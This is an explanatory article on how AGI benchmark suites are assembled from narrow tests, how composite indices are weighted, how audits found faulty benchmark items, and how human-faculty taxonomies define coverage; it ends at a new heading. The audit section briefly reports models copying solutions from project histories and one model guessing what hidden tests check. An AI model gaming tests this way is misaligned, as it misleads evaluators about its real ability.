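# Building one benchmark suite for artificial general intelligence from many narrow tasks, and choosing which tasks come first

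## Narrow tests and the idea of one test for general systems

A benchmark suite for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a collection of tests that evaluators run on one AI system to measure the range of things it can do. Most AI tests measure a single kind of skill, so anyone who wants to measure generality has to decide which tests belong together, connect one system to all of them, and report the results in a form that readers can compare. The idea has roots in the experimental psychology of the early 1970s, and it became a practical concern once language models began to do many different tasks passably.

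### The terms

A narrow task is a set of problems that tests one kind of skill, such as school mathematics or recognizing objects in photographs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, different systems might answer the same five hundred mathematics problems, with a point for each correct answer. A suite is a group of benchmarks that evaluators run and report together. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) discusses a starting point for a suite, five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in 2022: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form.

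AGI means an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute the exact definition, so whether a system qualifies depends a good deal on which one is used. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare nine definitions. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, without specifying which tasks or which people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out abilities with no clear economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could discuss almost anything and attempt almost any kind of written task. Morris and colleagues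 object that breadth without reliability is not enough, and they rate systems on both. On their scale, a "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

A proto-AGI, such as the language models of 2023, handles many kinds of task but still fails at some that most people manage. Morris and colleagues, who called such systems "Emerging AGI", judged that ChatGPT and its rivals could write short essays and simple code competently but did little better than an unskilled person in mathematics and factual accuracy. Performance was still uneven two years later. *A Definition of AGI* divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, adapts tests designed for people to each of them, and gives GPT-4 a total score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models did well in the domains that depend most on knowledge, and the worst gap the paper reports for systems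 of that time is in storing long-term memories.

### Why one high score does not establish generality

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) use it as their classic case of narrow AI and compare it with Watson, another IBM system that looked much broader. In early 2011 Watson beat two all-time champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, where the questions cover almost every subject, but it got wrong a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier in the United States would have answered correctly. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and have people score fresh data. Adams and colleagues liken this to performing brain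 surgery on a person for every new sort of task.

When a machine wins at a narrow task, people can easily mistake the win for evidence of broad ability, because that inference works fairly well for humans. A person's results in different fields of knowledge correlate to some extent, so a very good score in one is mild evidence about the others. For example, it is reasonable to expect a quiz champion to be able to learn an office job. The same expectation is not justified for a machine that wins a quiz, since engineers can build that one skill without the other abilities that accompany it in people.

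Developers also know what the well-known benchmarks contain and work towards them. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this complaint about ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that its designers intended as a test of general reasoning. The paper cites Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A high score may then reflect long preparation for one kind of puzzle.

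Adding tasks weakens both objections but does not remove them. Morris and colleagues remark that failing some of Marcus's five tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but passing all five would not clearly show that it is one. It is much harder to write a list of tasks that is both necessary and sufficient for AGI than a list that current systems fail.

### From psychology to the "living benchmark"

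The proposal to give one system many tasks together came from Allen Newell, who worked on both artificial intelligence and human psychology at Carnegie Mellon University. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, an invited commentary on the papers at a symposium, Newell (1973) praised each paper but said he could not see what they achieved together. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the recency effect in memory to the moon illusion. He also listed 24 either-or questions, such as nature versus nurture, that the experiments were supposed to settle but never did.

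Newell argued that people can do the same task by quite different methods, and that theorists took advantage of this. They specified a memory or a few elementary operations but left open the control structure, which determines which operation comes next. They could therefore make up a separate model for every experiment, and no result ever counted against the whole. Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out the experimental task, or they could study one complex task, such as chess, in all its aspects. The third remedy, "One Program for Many Tasks", is the relevant one here. It would keep the diverse collection of small experiments but construct a single system that performs them all and takes in the instructions for each. As a variant, he proposed one program that would take a standard intelligence test, either the Wechsler scale for adults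 or the Stanford-Binet. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), a short account of the paper, this third strategy occupied much of Newell's later career, in the form of the problem-solving architecture Soar.

Newell was seeking a theory of the human mind, and he wanted the many tasks to constrain theorists, not to rank machines. For testing AI, the relevant part is his condition that the same system must do all the tasks from instructions, without anyone rebuilding it between tasks.

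That condition, that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the agent, comes first in the list of requirements that Adams and colleagues adapted from earlier work by John Laird and Robert Wray. The twelve authors belonged to a small research community that had kept to the original aim of human-level AI while most of the field worked on specialised systems. Their article grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They listed 14 areas of human competency, including perception, memory, attention, reasoning, planning, learning, social interaction, emotion and the handling of quantities, and divided each into several parts. They also described seven scenarios for testing those competencies, such as learning unfamiliar video games, attending a virtual preschool, and walking into a stranger's house to make a cup of coffee.

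The individual tasks come from crossing the two lists. In one task for the virtual preschool, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam has left. When Sam returns, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. This tests whether the system can model another mind. Adams and colleagues hold that a reasonable test suite would cover all the competency areas and include some measure of performance for each task. They acknowledged that the list rested on intuition and that cognitive science could not yet supply a complete one.

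Adams and colleagues also saw that a long list of tasks could fail as a test of generality. A developer might write a specialised program for each task and join them with a simple selector, an approach they call the "big switch statement" after the programming construct that picks one branch among many. The combined system would pass the suite but be no more general than its parts. Newell had made the same complaint about the work of theorists. As a partial defence, Adams and colleagues point out that many of the competencies involve learning, so even the specialised programs would have to learn a great deal. They also recommend using a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in settings that aren't fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook rather than a particular one.

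By 2023 such a suite would have been immediately useful for assessing existing systems. Morris and colleagues sorted these systems into levels by depth of performance and breadth of tasks, but conceded that their placements were approximate and that an unambiguous classification would need a standardised benchmark, which they did not supply. *AGI Defined*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that their paper contains neither a list of the tasks a general system must perform nor a method for choosing them. Morris and colleagues called on other researchers to develop a "living benchmark", with a mechanism for adding new tasks. They wanted the tasks to resemble things that people value in real life, even if that made them harder to score.

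The request has gone unmet for some time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which reviews competing ways to settle claims about AGI, still classes "Levels of AGI" as a set of requirements for future suites rather than a battery of tests that anyone could run. Google DeepMind returned to the subject with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which starts with a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

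### The Metaculus proposal of 2022

The year before "Levels of AGI" appeared, Metaculus proposed a more concrete plan. Metaculus is a website where forecasters assign probabilities to future events, and many of its questions concern AI. In *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event*, it announced that it was "strongly considering" a yearly test of the most generally intelligent systems available to it. The event would give researchers an occasion to agree on the state of the art, give forecasters yearly feedback, and show some of the "shape" of machine capabilities, meaning their particular strengths and gaps.

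The main argument for a yearly event was that it could stop developers from preparing for specific tasks. Developers can optimise for a fixed benchmark while they build their systems, so it becomes a worse measure of generality. An annual event could set new tasks each time and keep them secret from developers until the day. It would test what the AI researcher François Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, which is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before.

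Metaculus asked readers for ideas and listed six properties of an ideal benchmark:

1. It would engage a broad and diverse set of AI researchers and give forecast-based discussion of AGI a focal point.
2. It would measure generality and adaptability, beyond performance on a fixed set of tasks known beforehand.
3. It would supply forecasting questions with a lifetime of one year.
4. It would yield some signal about the kinds of capability that an AGI is likely to have.
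5. It would express generality as a quantity and rank more general systems above less general ones, where a simpler test would return only "general" or "not general".
6. It would register differences in generality even among the weakly general systems of the day.

Some readers liked the plan as a possible warning of AGI's arrival. Others saw practical problems, and one feared that a well-publicised contest would speed up AI development. The organisers replied that nothing should go ahead until they had weighed the consequences.

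Metaculus appears never to have held the event. *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, by chief executive Dempsey, lists 13 new forecasting tournaments, a hackathon and a week of talks, but does not mention an AGI benchmark. The event could have taken place later, but no results or cancellation notice seem to have appeared since. Metaculus did later run an "AI Forecasting Benchmark". The EA Forum's topic page *Metaculus* lists its results under the heading "Can AI Outpredict Humans?" Judging by its title, the benchmark tests only forecasting, which would make it narrow in the sense given above.

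### What a builder has to decide

After the event, the six properties remained a fair statement of what people want from such a suite, and trying to satisfy them raises a series of design questions. The first is coverage. A suite can measure generality only if its tasks represent some larger range of tasks, which might be the jobs people do for pay, the competencies in a psychologist's list, or something else.

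A system also needs an interface to the tests before it can take them. A commenter on the Metaculus proposal gave the example of a car that must read an unfamiliar road sign and react correctly. A partly general system might read the sign but fail at the driving, so the commenter wanted to break the task into steps and test each one. The commenter pointed out that this would be a lot of work for the benchmark's designers and for developers, who would have to connect their AI to every part of the benchmark.

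Ranking systems by generality also requires a common scale, because a percentage of correct answers in mathematics cannot be compared directly with the hours a system needs to learn a video game. Even with a common scale, somebody must choose how to combine the scores. Suppose one system scores 60 out of 100 in each of ten areas, and another scores 100 in six areas and zero in the other four. Both average 60, although most people would say the first is more general. Only the first would pass if the rule required at least 50 in every area.

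Setting new tasks every year keeps developers from preparing for them, but it makes scores harder to compare across years, because a rise may mean that the systems improved or that the tasks became easier. Another commenter doubted that the questions would stay secret for even one round, since a company that runs its model on its own servers could record them. The commenter suggested that companies might agree not to do this.

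Nobody can build the whole suite at once, so its builders must choose which tasks come first. Adams and colleagues deliberately left their competencies unranked. They observed that researchers in developmental robotics start with perception and movement and expect language to follow, while those who favour logic start with language and inference, so any official order would favour one camp. They expected that the organisers of a competition would have to make such a choice. A suite aimed at proto-AGI is meant to detect differences among weakly general systems. One criterion for choosing its first tasks, which does not depend on a theory of intelligence, is therefore whether some current systems pass a task and others fail it.

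## Assembling a suite from benchmarks that already exist

The quickest way to build a suite is to collect existing tests. Researchers have done this since the early 2010s, and the two best-known composite scores of 2026 also come from this method. It takes about six steps, though builders often skip some.

### The steps

A builder first lists the candidate benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, catalogs 84 benchmarks with over 4.5 million items (single questions or tasks) in total.

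The builder then sorts the candidates by ability and by format. The chapter uses four axes: domain, type of response, structure of the evaluation, and the languages and cultures covered. A response may be a pass or fail, a fraction of full marks, a rating on a scale, or a preference between two answers. The structure may be a fixed list of questions, a growing list, or an environment in which the system acts over many turns. The builder can then see which abilities have dozens of tests and which have none.

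The next step is to look for near-duplicates. SWE-bench tests whether a system can repair real faults in open-source software. The full set has 2,294 tasks, and a cleaned version called SWE-bench Verified has 500 of the same tasks, so a suite with both would count those 500 twice. It is harder to tell whether two benchmarks with different questions measure the same thing. *Benchmark correlations*, from the research institute Epoch AI, compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI systems. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, where 1 means an identical ranking. Discarding every benchmark that ranks systems much like another would leave very little, so it is safer to look for overlap in the items themselves.

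The fourth step is to check licences and answer keys. SuperGLUE, a 2019 language suite, included only datasets that researchers could legally use and redistribute. To use a private test, the builder needs an agreement with its owner. To check an answer key, competent people must attempt the items and compare their answers with the official ones, which is slow and expensive.

The builder must then fix the version of every part. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows how much one well-known test can vary. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks, because 16 do not work reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, and scores rose significantly although the tasks were the same. A version number must therefore cover the harness and the settings as well as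 the questions.

Finally, the builder runs every system on every part and records the scores in a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. If some scores are missing, a plain average compares systems on different items. For example, LiveCodeBench, a programming test that adds new problems over time, has a table of 72 models by 1,055 problems, but Stanford AIMS Lab notes that only 88.8% of the cells have a score, because the older models were tested on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. These gaps are not random, since the older models also tend to be less capable.

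### Earlier collections

The Arcade Learning Environment, which researchers at the University of Alberta introduced in 2012, collected dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. The games and their scoring already existed, so the researchers only had to supply a common interface through which a program received the screen image and chose a joystick action. In 2015 DeepMind reported that one learning method, with the same settings throughout, did about as well as a professional games tester on more than half of 49 games. In 2020 its Agent57 beat the measured score of a human player on all 57 games in the standard set. But DeepMind trained a separate copy of the system for each game, and a copy that had mastered one game could not play the next. The suite showed that a learning method was general, but it did not meet Newell's condition that one system do all the tasks.

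GLUE (2018) did the same for English. It combined nine tasks, most of them from existing datasets, and averaged the scores into one number. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a German benchmark for public administration, describes GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE as covering tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, detecting sentiment, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Systems passed GLUE's human baseline within about a year. The organisers replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, which had eight tasks, six of them not in GLUE, and systems passed its human baseline too by early 2021. Here too developers could train a separate copy of their model for each task.

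That changed with MMLU (2020), which put its questions to models directly. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for real examinations. For several years nearly every developer quoted an MMLU score. Researchers later found a fair number of errors in the answer key, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, took over much of its role.

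BIG-bench (2022) contains 204 tasks contributed by more than 400 volunteer researchers. Dalerci and colleagues list its areas as including linguistics, common-sense reasoning, the sciences and coding. The suite was broad but uneven and expensive to run, and most later users ran only a subset of 23 hard tasks. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its GPT-4 results after finding that parts of it were in the training data. The presence of test items or their solutions in training data is called contamination.

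Stanford University released HELM in the same year and gave the last of the six steps more attention than the developers of earlier suites had. HELM had 42 scenarios, about half of them new to mainstream language model evaluation, and used up to seven measures, including accuracy and fairness. By the HELM team's count, developers had previously tested the average model on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. The team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96%. The original list of scenarios is dated, but the software and the approach are still in use. The Stanford inventory includes African, Chinese and Thai test sets that run on HELM's software.

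### Two current composites

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of a few difficult tests. Version 5.0.1 of November 2026 has nine parts in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Test | What the system does | Size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
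| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Prepares files for simulated business projects that run over several weeks | 91 tasks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Completes office workflows across simulated business applications | 657 tasks | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers professional questions from long documents | 100 tasks | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in real open-source projects | 132 tasks | 15% |
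| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical work by typing commands | 66 tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out research workflows by typing commands | 70 tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves physics problems | 40 problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions, with some credit for not inventing answers | 3,000 questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers questions from a refined edition of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test | 1,000 questions | 10% |

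Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its index. In January 2026 it dropped MMLU-Pro, a programming test and a school mathematics competition. In September it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, and in October it removed four more tests. When it announced version 4.3 in September, the company said the recent changes brought the index closer to real-world problem solving, added private test sets to prevent gaming, and reduced saturation, the state in which the best systems score near the maximum. One of the new tests in that version, AutomationBench-AA, uses held-out tasks from the software company Zapier. Adding it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% of the index.

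This policy keeps the index useful for comparing the newest systems, but like the yearly tasks that Metaculus proposed, it makes scores harder to compare over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 63 for Claude Opus 5 in early August, but the same model scored 51 the following month on the harder version 4.3. For this reason Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, stores the index version and date with every score in his gallery of language models. Each new version also leaves a backlog of models to test. When Raschka copied the data on 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis had a total under version 5.0.

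Epoch's Capabilities Index includes many more tests, 41 by Epoch AI's count in mid-2026, and keeps the old ones. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to the benchmarks Epoch AI tracks, seven of which also feed the index. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It supplements them with older ones, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). These are easy for today's best systems, but they help place weaker and earlier models on the same scale. Rather than averaging the scores, the index uses a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of systems that have taken several benchmarks.

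Epoch AI's statistical model can work with missing scores, so an AI model needs results on only four benchmarks to qualify. Some of those results come from developers' own reports, and Epoch acknowledges that developers may select the ones that make their models look good. It tries to limit this bias by running some tests itself and by taking scores from independent leaderboards that publish all results, good or bad. Epoch accepts only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it left out WebDev Arena, which uses Elo ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis includes an Elo-rated test, AA-Briefcase, by subtracting 500 from the rating and dividing by 2,000.

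### What audits found in the parts

Neither composite can be more reliable than its answer keys, and audits in 2026 found many faults in three respected benchmarks. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task consists of a reported problem and the tests that the project's programmers wrote for the fix. The system receives the report but not the tests, and it succeeds only if its fix passes all of them. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers to a task, and in August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

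That review missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read type information from Python code, but the tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the task never mentioned, so a valid solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description had left out.

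The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so it cannot be extrapolated to all 500. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because an audit of failures would rarely catch tests that are so lenient that models pass them. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% error rate Epoch had estimated earlier. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

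OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, reviewing separately, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. It also found misleading descriptions and tests that incomplete repairs could pass.

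OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because its models compete on these tests, but an outside audit also found flawed tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who audited the full set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That range is consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied the solutions from the projects' own histories.

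Original, expensive problems written as examination questions can also contain errors, so a collector has to check them as well as material like those GitHub discussions. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems specifically to test AI, and Epoch AI kept them unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced a new edition that addressed errors in 42%. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

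### How faulty items change a combined score

The effect on a score is easy to work out. Let *b* be the share of faulty items in a benchmark, *s* the proportion of sound items that a system passes, and *f* the proportion of faulty ones that it passes. Its score is then

(1 − *b*) × *s* + *b* × *f*.

If nobody can pass the faulty items, *f* is zero and the highest possible score is 1 − *b*. On a benchmark with 30% faulty items, a perfect system scores 70%. If that benchmark makes up a tenth of a suite, the best possible total falls from 100 to 97. A ten-point gap between systems on the sound items also shrinks to seven points on the whole benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Verified may have been near the highest possible. If all 82 or so of the faulty tasks were impossible, no system could score above about 84%, and the best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%. Progress had seemed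 to slow, and the benchmark could not show whether the models or the tests were responsible.

Faulty items can change the ranking as well as cap the scores, because some systems pass them for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. Suppose that 30% of the items are faulty. System A passes 90% of the sound items and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 63%. System B passes 80% of the sound items and 40% of the faulty ones, so it scores 68% and ranks first, even though A is better at programming.

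Models do sometimes pass broken tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning linked the parameter to a later release of the software and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it. On SWE-bench Pro, the best reported score is 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this, since they were the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Remembered solutions and lucky guesses may explain the rest.

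Marking errors do more harm when the marking rules are strict. GDP.pdf, in the Artificial Analysis index, has 1,275 marking criteria for 100 tasks, and an answer must meet every criterion for its task. If just 1% of the criteria were wrong, at random, about 12% of the tasks would be impossible to pass. Epoch's index gives more credit for success on hard benchmarks, and a faulty answer key would make a benchmark look harder than it is.

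Many benchmark repairs have made little difference to rankings. When Artificial Analysis corrected several of its graders in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the order of the models stayed largely the same. Epoch calculated that leaving out its 16 unreliable SWE-bench tasks would move one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. These repairs were small, so they are weak evidence about benchmarks in which a third of the items are faulty. Stanford University (2025) reports that developers often use benchmark scores to decide on funding and research, so a wrong ranking can direct money to a weaker model.

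### What is easy to collect, and what is not

A more serious objection is that a suite built from existing benchmarks favours material that was easy to collect. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford Internet Institute review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38% of the benchmarks it covered reuse existing benchmarks or examinations. MMLU's questions came from practice papers that were free online. SWE-bench exists because GitHub already contained the problems, the repairs and the tests.

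The Artificial Analysis index does not cover all 14 areas of competency that Adams and colleagues listed in 2012. None of its nine tests is mainly about social interaction or emotion, and none requires a system to move through a physical space. The index uses mostly English text. Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, and in November 2026 it also previewed a test in which language models control a simulated robot, but those results don't affect the index total. A system could therefore lead the index and still be unable to follow a conversation in Swahili or find its way around a kitchen. Google DeepMind has also listed abilities that existing benchmarks cover poorly.

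Adding more benchmarks of the same kind will not fill these gaps. As a small example, Dalerci and colleagues note that many non-English tests are translations of American ones, and a question about US civics is no more relevant to a German civil servant when it is asked in German. Epoch had to build a new test, EBR-bench, to find out whether AI systems learn from experience. Models play a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch saw little sign that they improved with practice. Learning from experience is a basic part of human intelligence, and a composite made only of single-attempt tests would have missed this weakness.

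The reasons to collect existing benchmarks are mainly practical: the builder avoids most of the cost of writing questions and can add a new test within weeks. Epoch added nine benchmarks to its list in June 2026 and another 13 in early July. OpenAI has paid experts to write private tasks and reviewers to grade them, and it calls that approach resource-intensive. A collected suite still costs money to run. Artificial Analysis reported an average cost per task of $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.3 of its index.

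Outsiders can also inspect a collected suite. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, weights and version history. Epoch AI publishes task definitions for several benchmarks and lets readers open the records of individual runs. Anyone who distrusts the total score can examine the individual benchmarks, drop one and recalculate it. The LessWrong audit was possible because the SWE-bench Pro tasks were public, and audits are becoming cheaper because AI systems can now do the first round of checking. If somebody pays for the repairs, this makes it more reasonable to start with imperfect tests and fix them.

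Auditors can inspect public tasks, but developers can see them just as easily, and the tasks can end up in training data. By September 2026, nearly half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index came from tests with private questions or answers. These tests are harder to train for, but an outsider who suspects a wrong answer has to rely on the test's owner to check it.

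## What the tasks should be a sample of

Identifying a gap in a suite requires some idea of what the suite should contain. The Artificial Analysis index has no section on social interaction or physical movement, and whether that is a fault depends on the larger set of tasks that its total score is meant to represent. Coverage is the relation between the tasks in a suite and this larger set, or task space. Opinion polls depend on the same relation: a thousand voters can represent an electorate because the pollster knows who belongs to it and chooses people so that each group has its proper share.

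Defining a task space means deciding which tasks belong to it and how much each one counts. Let *w*(*t*) be the share of the space that task *t* makes up, and *p*(*t*) the probability that a system succeeds at it. The tester wants to know the sum of *w*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) over all tasks in the space. A suite's average score is a fair estimate of that sum only if the builder draws tasks in proportion to *w* or corrects the weights afterwards. Suppose a system passes 90% of written tasks and 10% of physical ones, and each kind makes up half the space. Its true success rate is 50%, but it would score about 82% on a suite with nine written tasks for every physical one. Adding more tasks in the same mix would make that score more precise without bringing it closer to 50%.

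Researchers have proposed three main things for the tasks to sample: human mental faculties, all the environments a computer could simulate, and the work people do for pay.

### Human faculties

If AGI means a system that matches people, psychologists have already classified what people can do and have tests for much of it. *A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence. The theory summarises more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and treats each group as measuring one ability. CHC theory arranges abilities in levels, from general intelligence through broad abilities, such as visual processing, to narrow ones, such as scanning a picture for a path. Since the late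 1990s, publishers have revised almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals to fit this structure.

The paper's ten domains are broad abilities from this theory. Hendrycks and colleagues give each a tenth of the total, to favour breadth. The table breaks down the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
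| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in text, sound and images | 2% | 4% |
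| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

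Each ability is divided into narrower ones, each worth a fixed share of the points. GPT-5 earned its seven points for reasoning with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds, and half marks for induction. It got nothing for adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its attempts. All four of its retrieval points were for fluency, and it got none of the four points available for avoiding invented facts.

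*A Definition of AGI* contains no dataset, although its table looks like benchmark results. It specifies a long list of tasks, with examples, and testers have to supply the actual questions. To test long-term storage, for example, a tester might show the system a film and ask about the plot a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues expect testers to use the best tests available at the time, and they usually treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. The advantage is that developers have no fixed set of questions to train on. However, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two testers can reach different totals for the same system, and nobody can get a new score just by running a program. In August 2026 the paper's project page still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

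The best argument for testing faculties separately is that it can expose weaknesses that don't show in ordinary work. A language model with no lasting memory can do a programmer's task well enough by taking in a whole codebase as one very long input. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". This one uses a lot of compute, and it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A direct test of memory immediately reveals the problem, which a suite of short jobs might never expose.

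*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, draws on a wider range of research, including brain imaging and studies of patients, and lists a different set of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to be unable to do some things that most people can.

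They also propose a protocol with three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, stay private, and vary in format and in how hard people find them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people takes the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
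3. For each faculty, testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The result is a cognitive profile, a set of separate scores in place of one total.

The human sample fills a gap in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave the tester to judge what a well-educated adult could do. But DeepMind has published a plan, not measurements, and the profiles in its paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind is developing private tests with academic researchers and has held a public hackathon to attract more tests.

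Both lists contain ten abilities, but they differ in what they include and how they group it. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as an ability, whereas DeepMind measures it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics make up 30% of the Hendrycks total, but in DeepMind's taxonomy world knowledge is one part of memory and reading is one part of perception. DeepMind lists social cognition as a separate ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over common sense, the recognition of facial expressions and reasoning about other minds. A suite with no test of metacognition could cover everything on the Hendrycks list and still miss one of DeepMind's ten abilities. The weights are also a matter of judgment, and researchers disagree about whether to add the ten scores together.

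The Tong test, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), organises abilities by child development instead. BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* describes six dimensions: vision, language, cognition, motion, learning and value. Systems do everyday chores in a simulated home and are measured against the stages of children's development. In the published top five, all 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 24.5. It scored 68.1 for selecting gifts but only 5.0 for jigsaw puzzles and 3.3 for understanding buttons. The test covers movement and values, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, and starts with abilities so basic that a test for adults would be unlikely to include them.

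### Whether a human taxonomy fits machines

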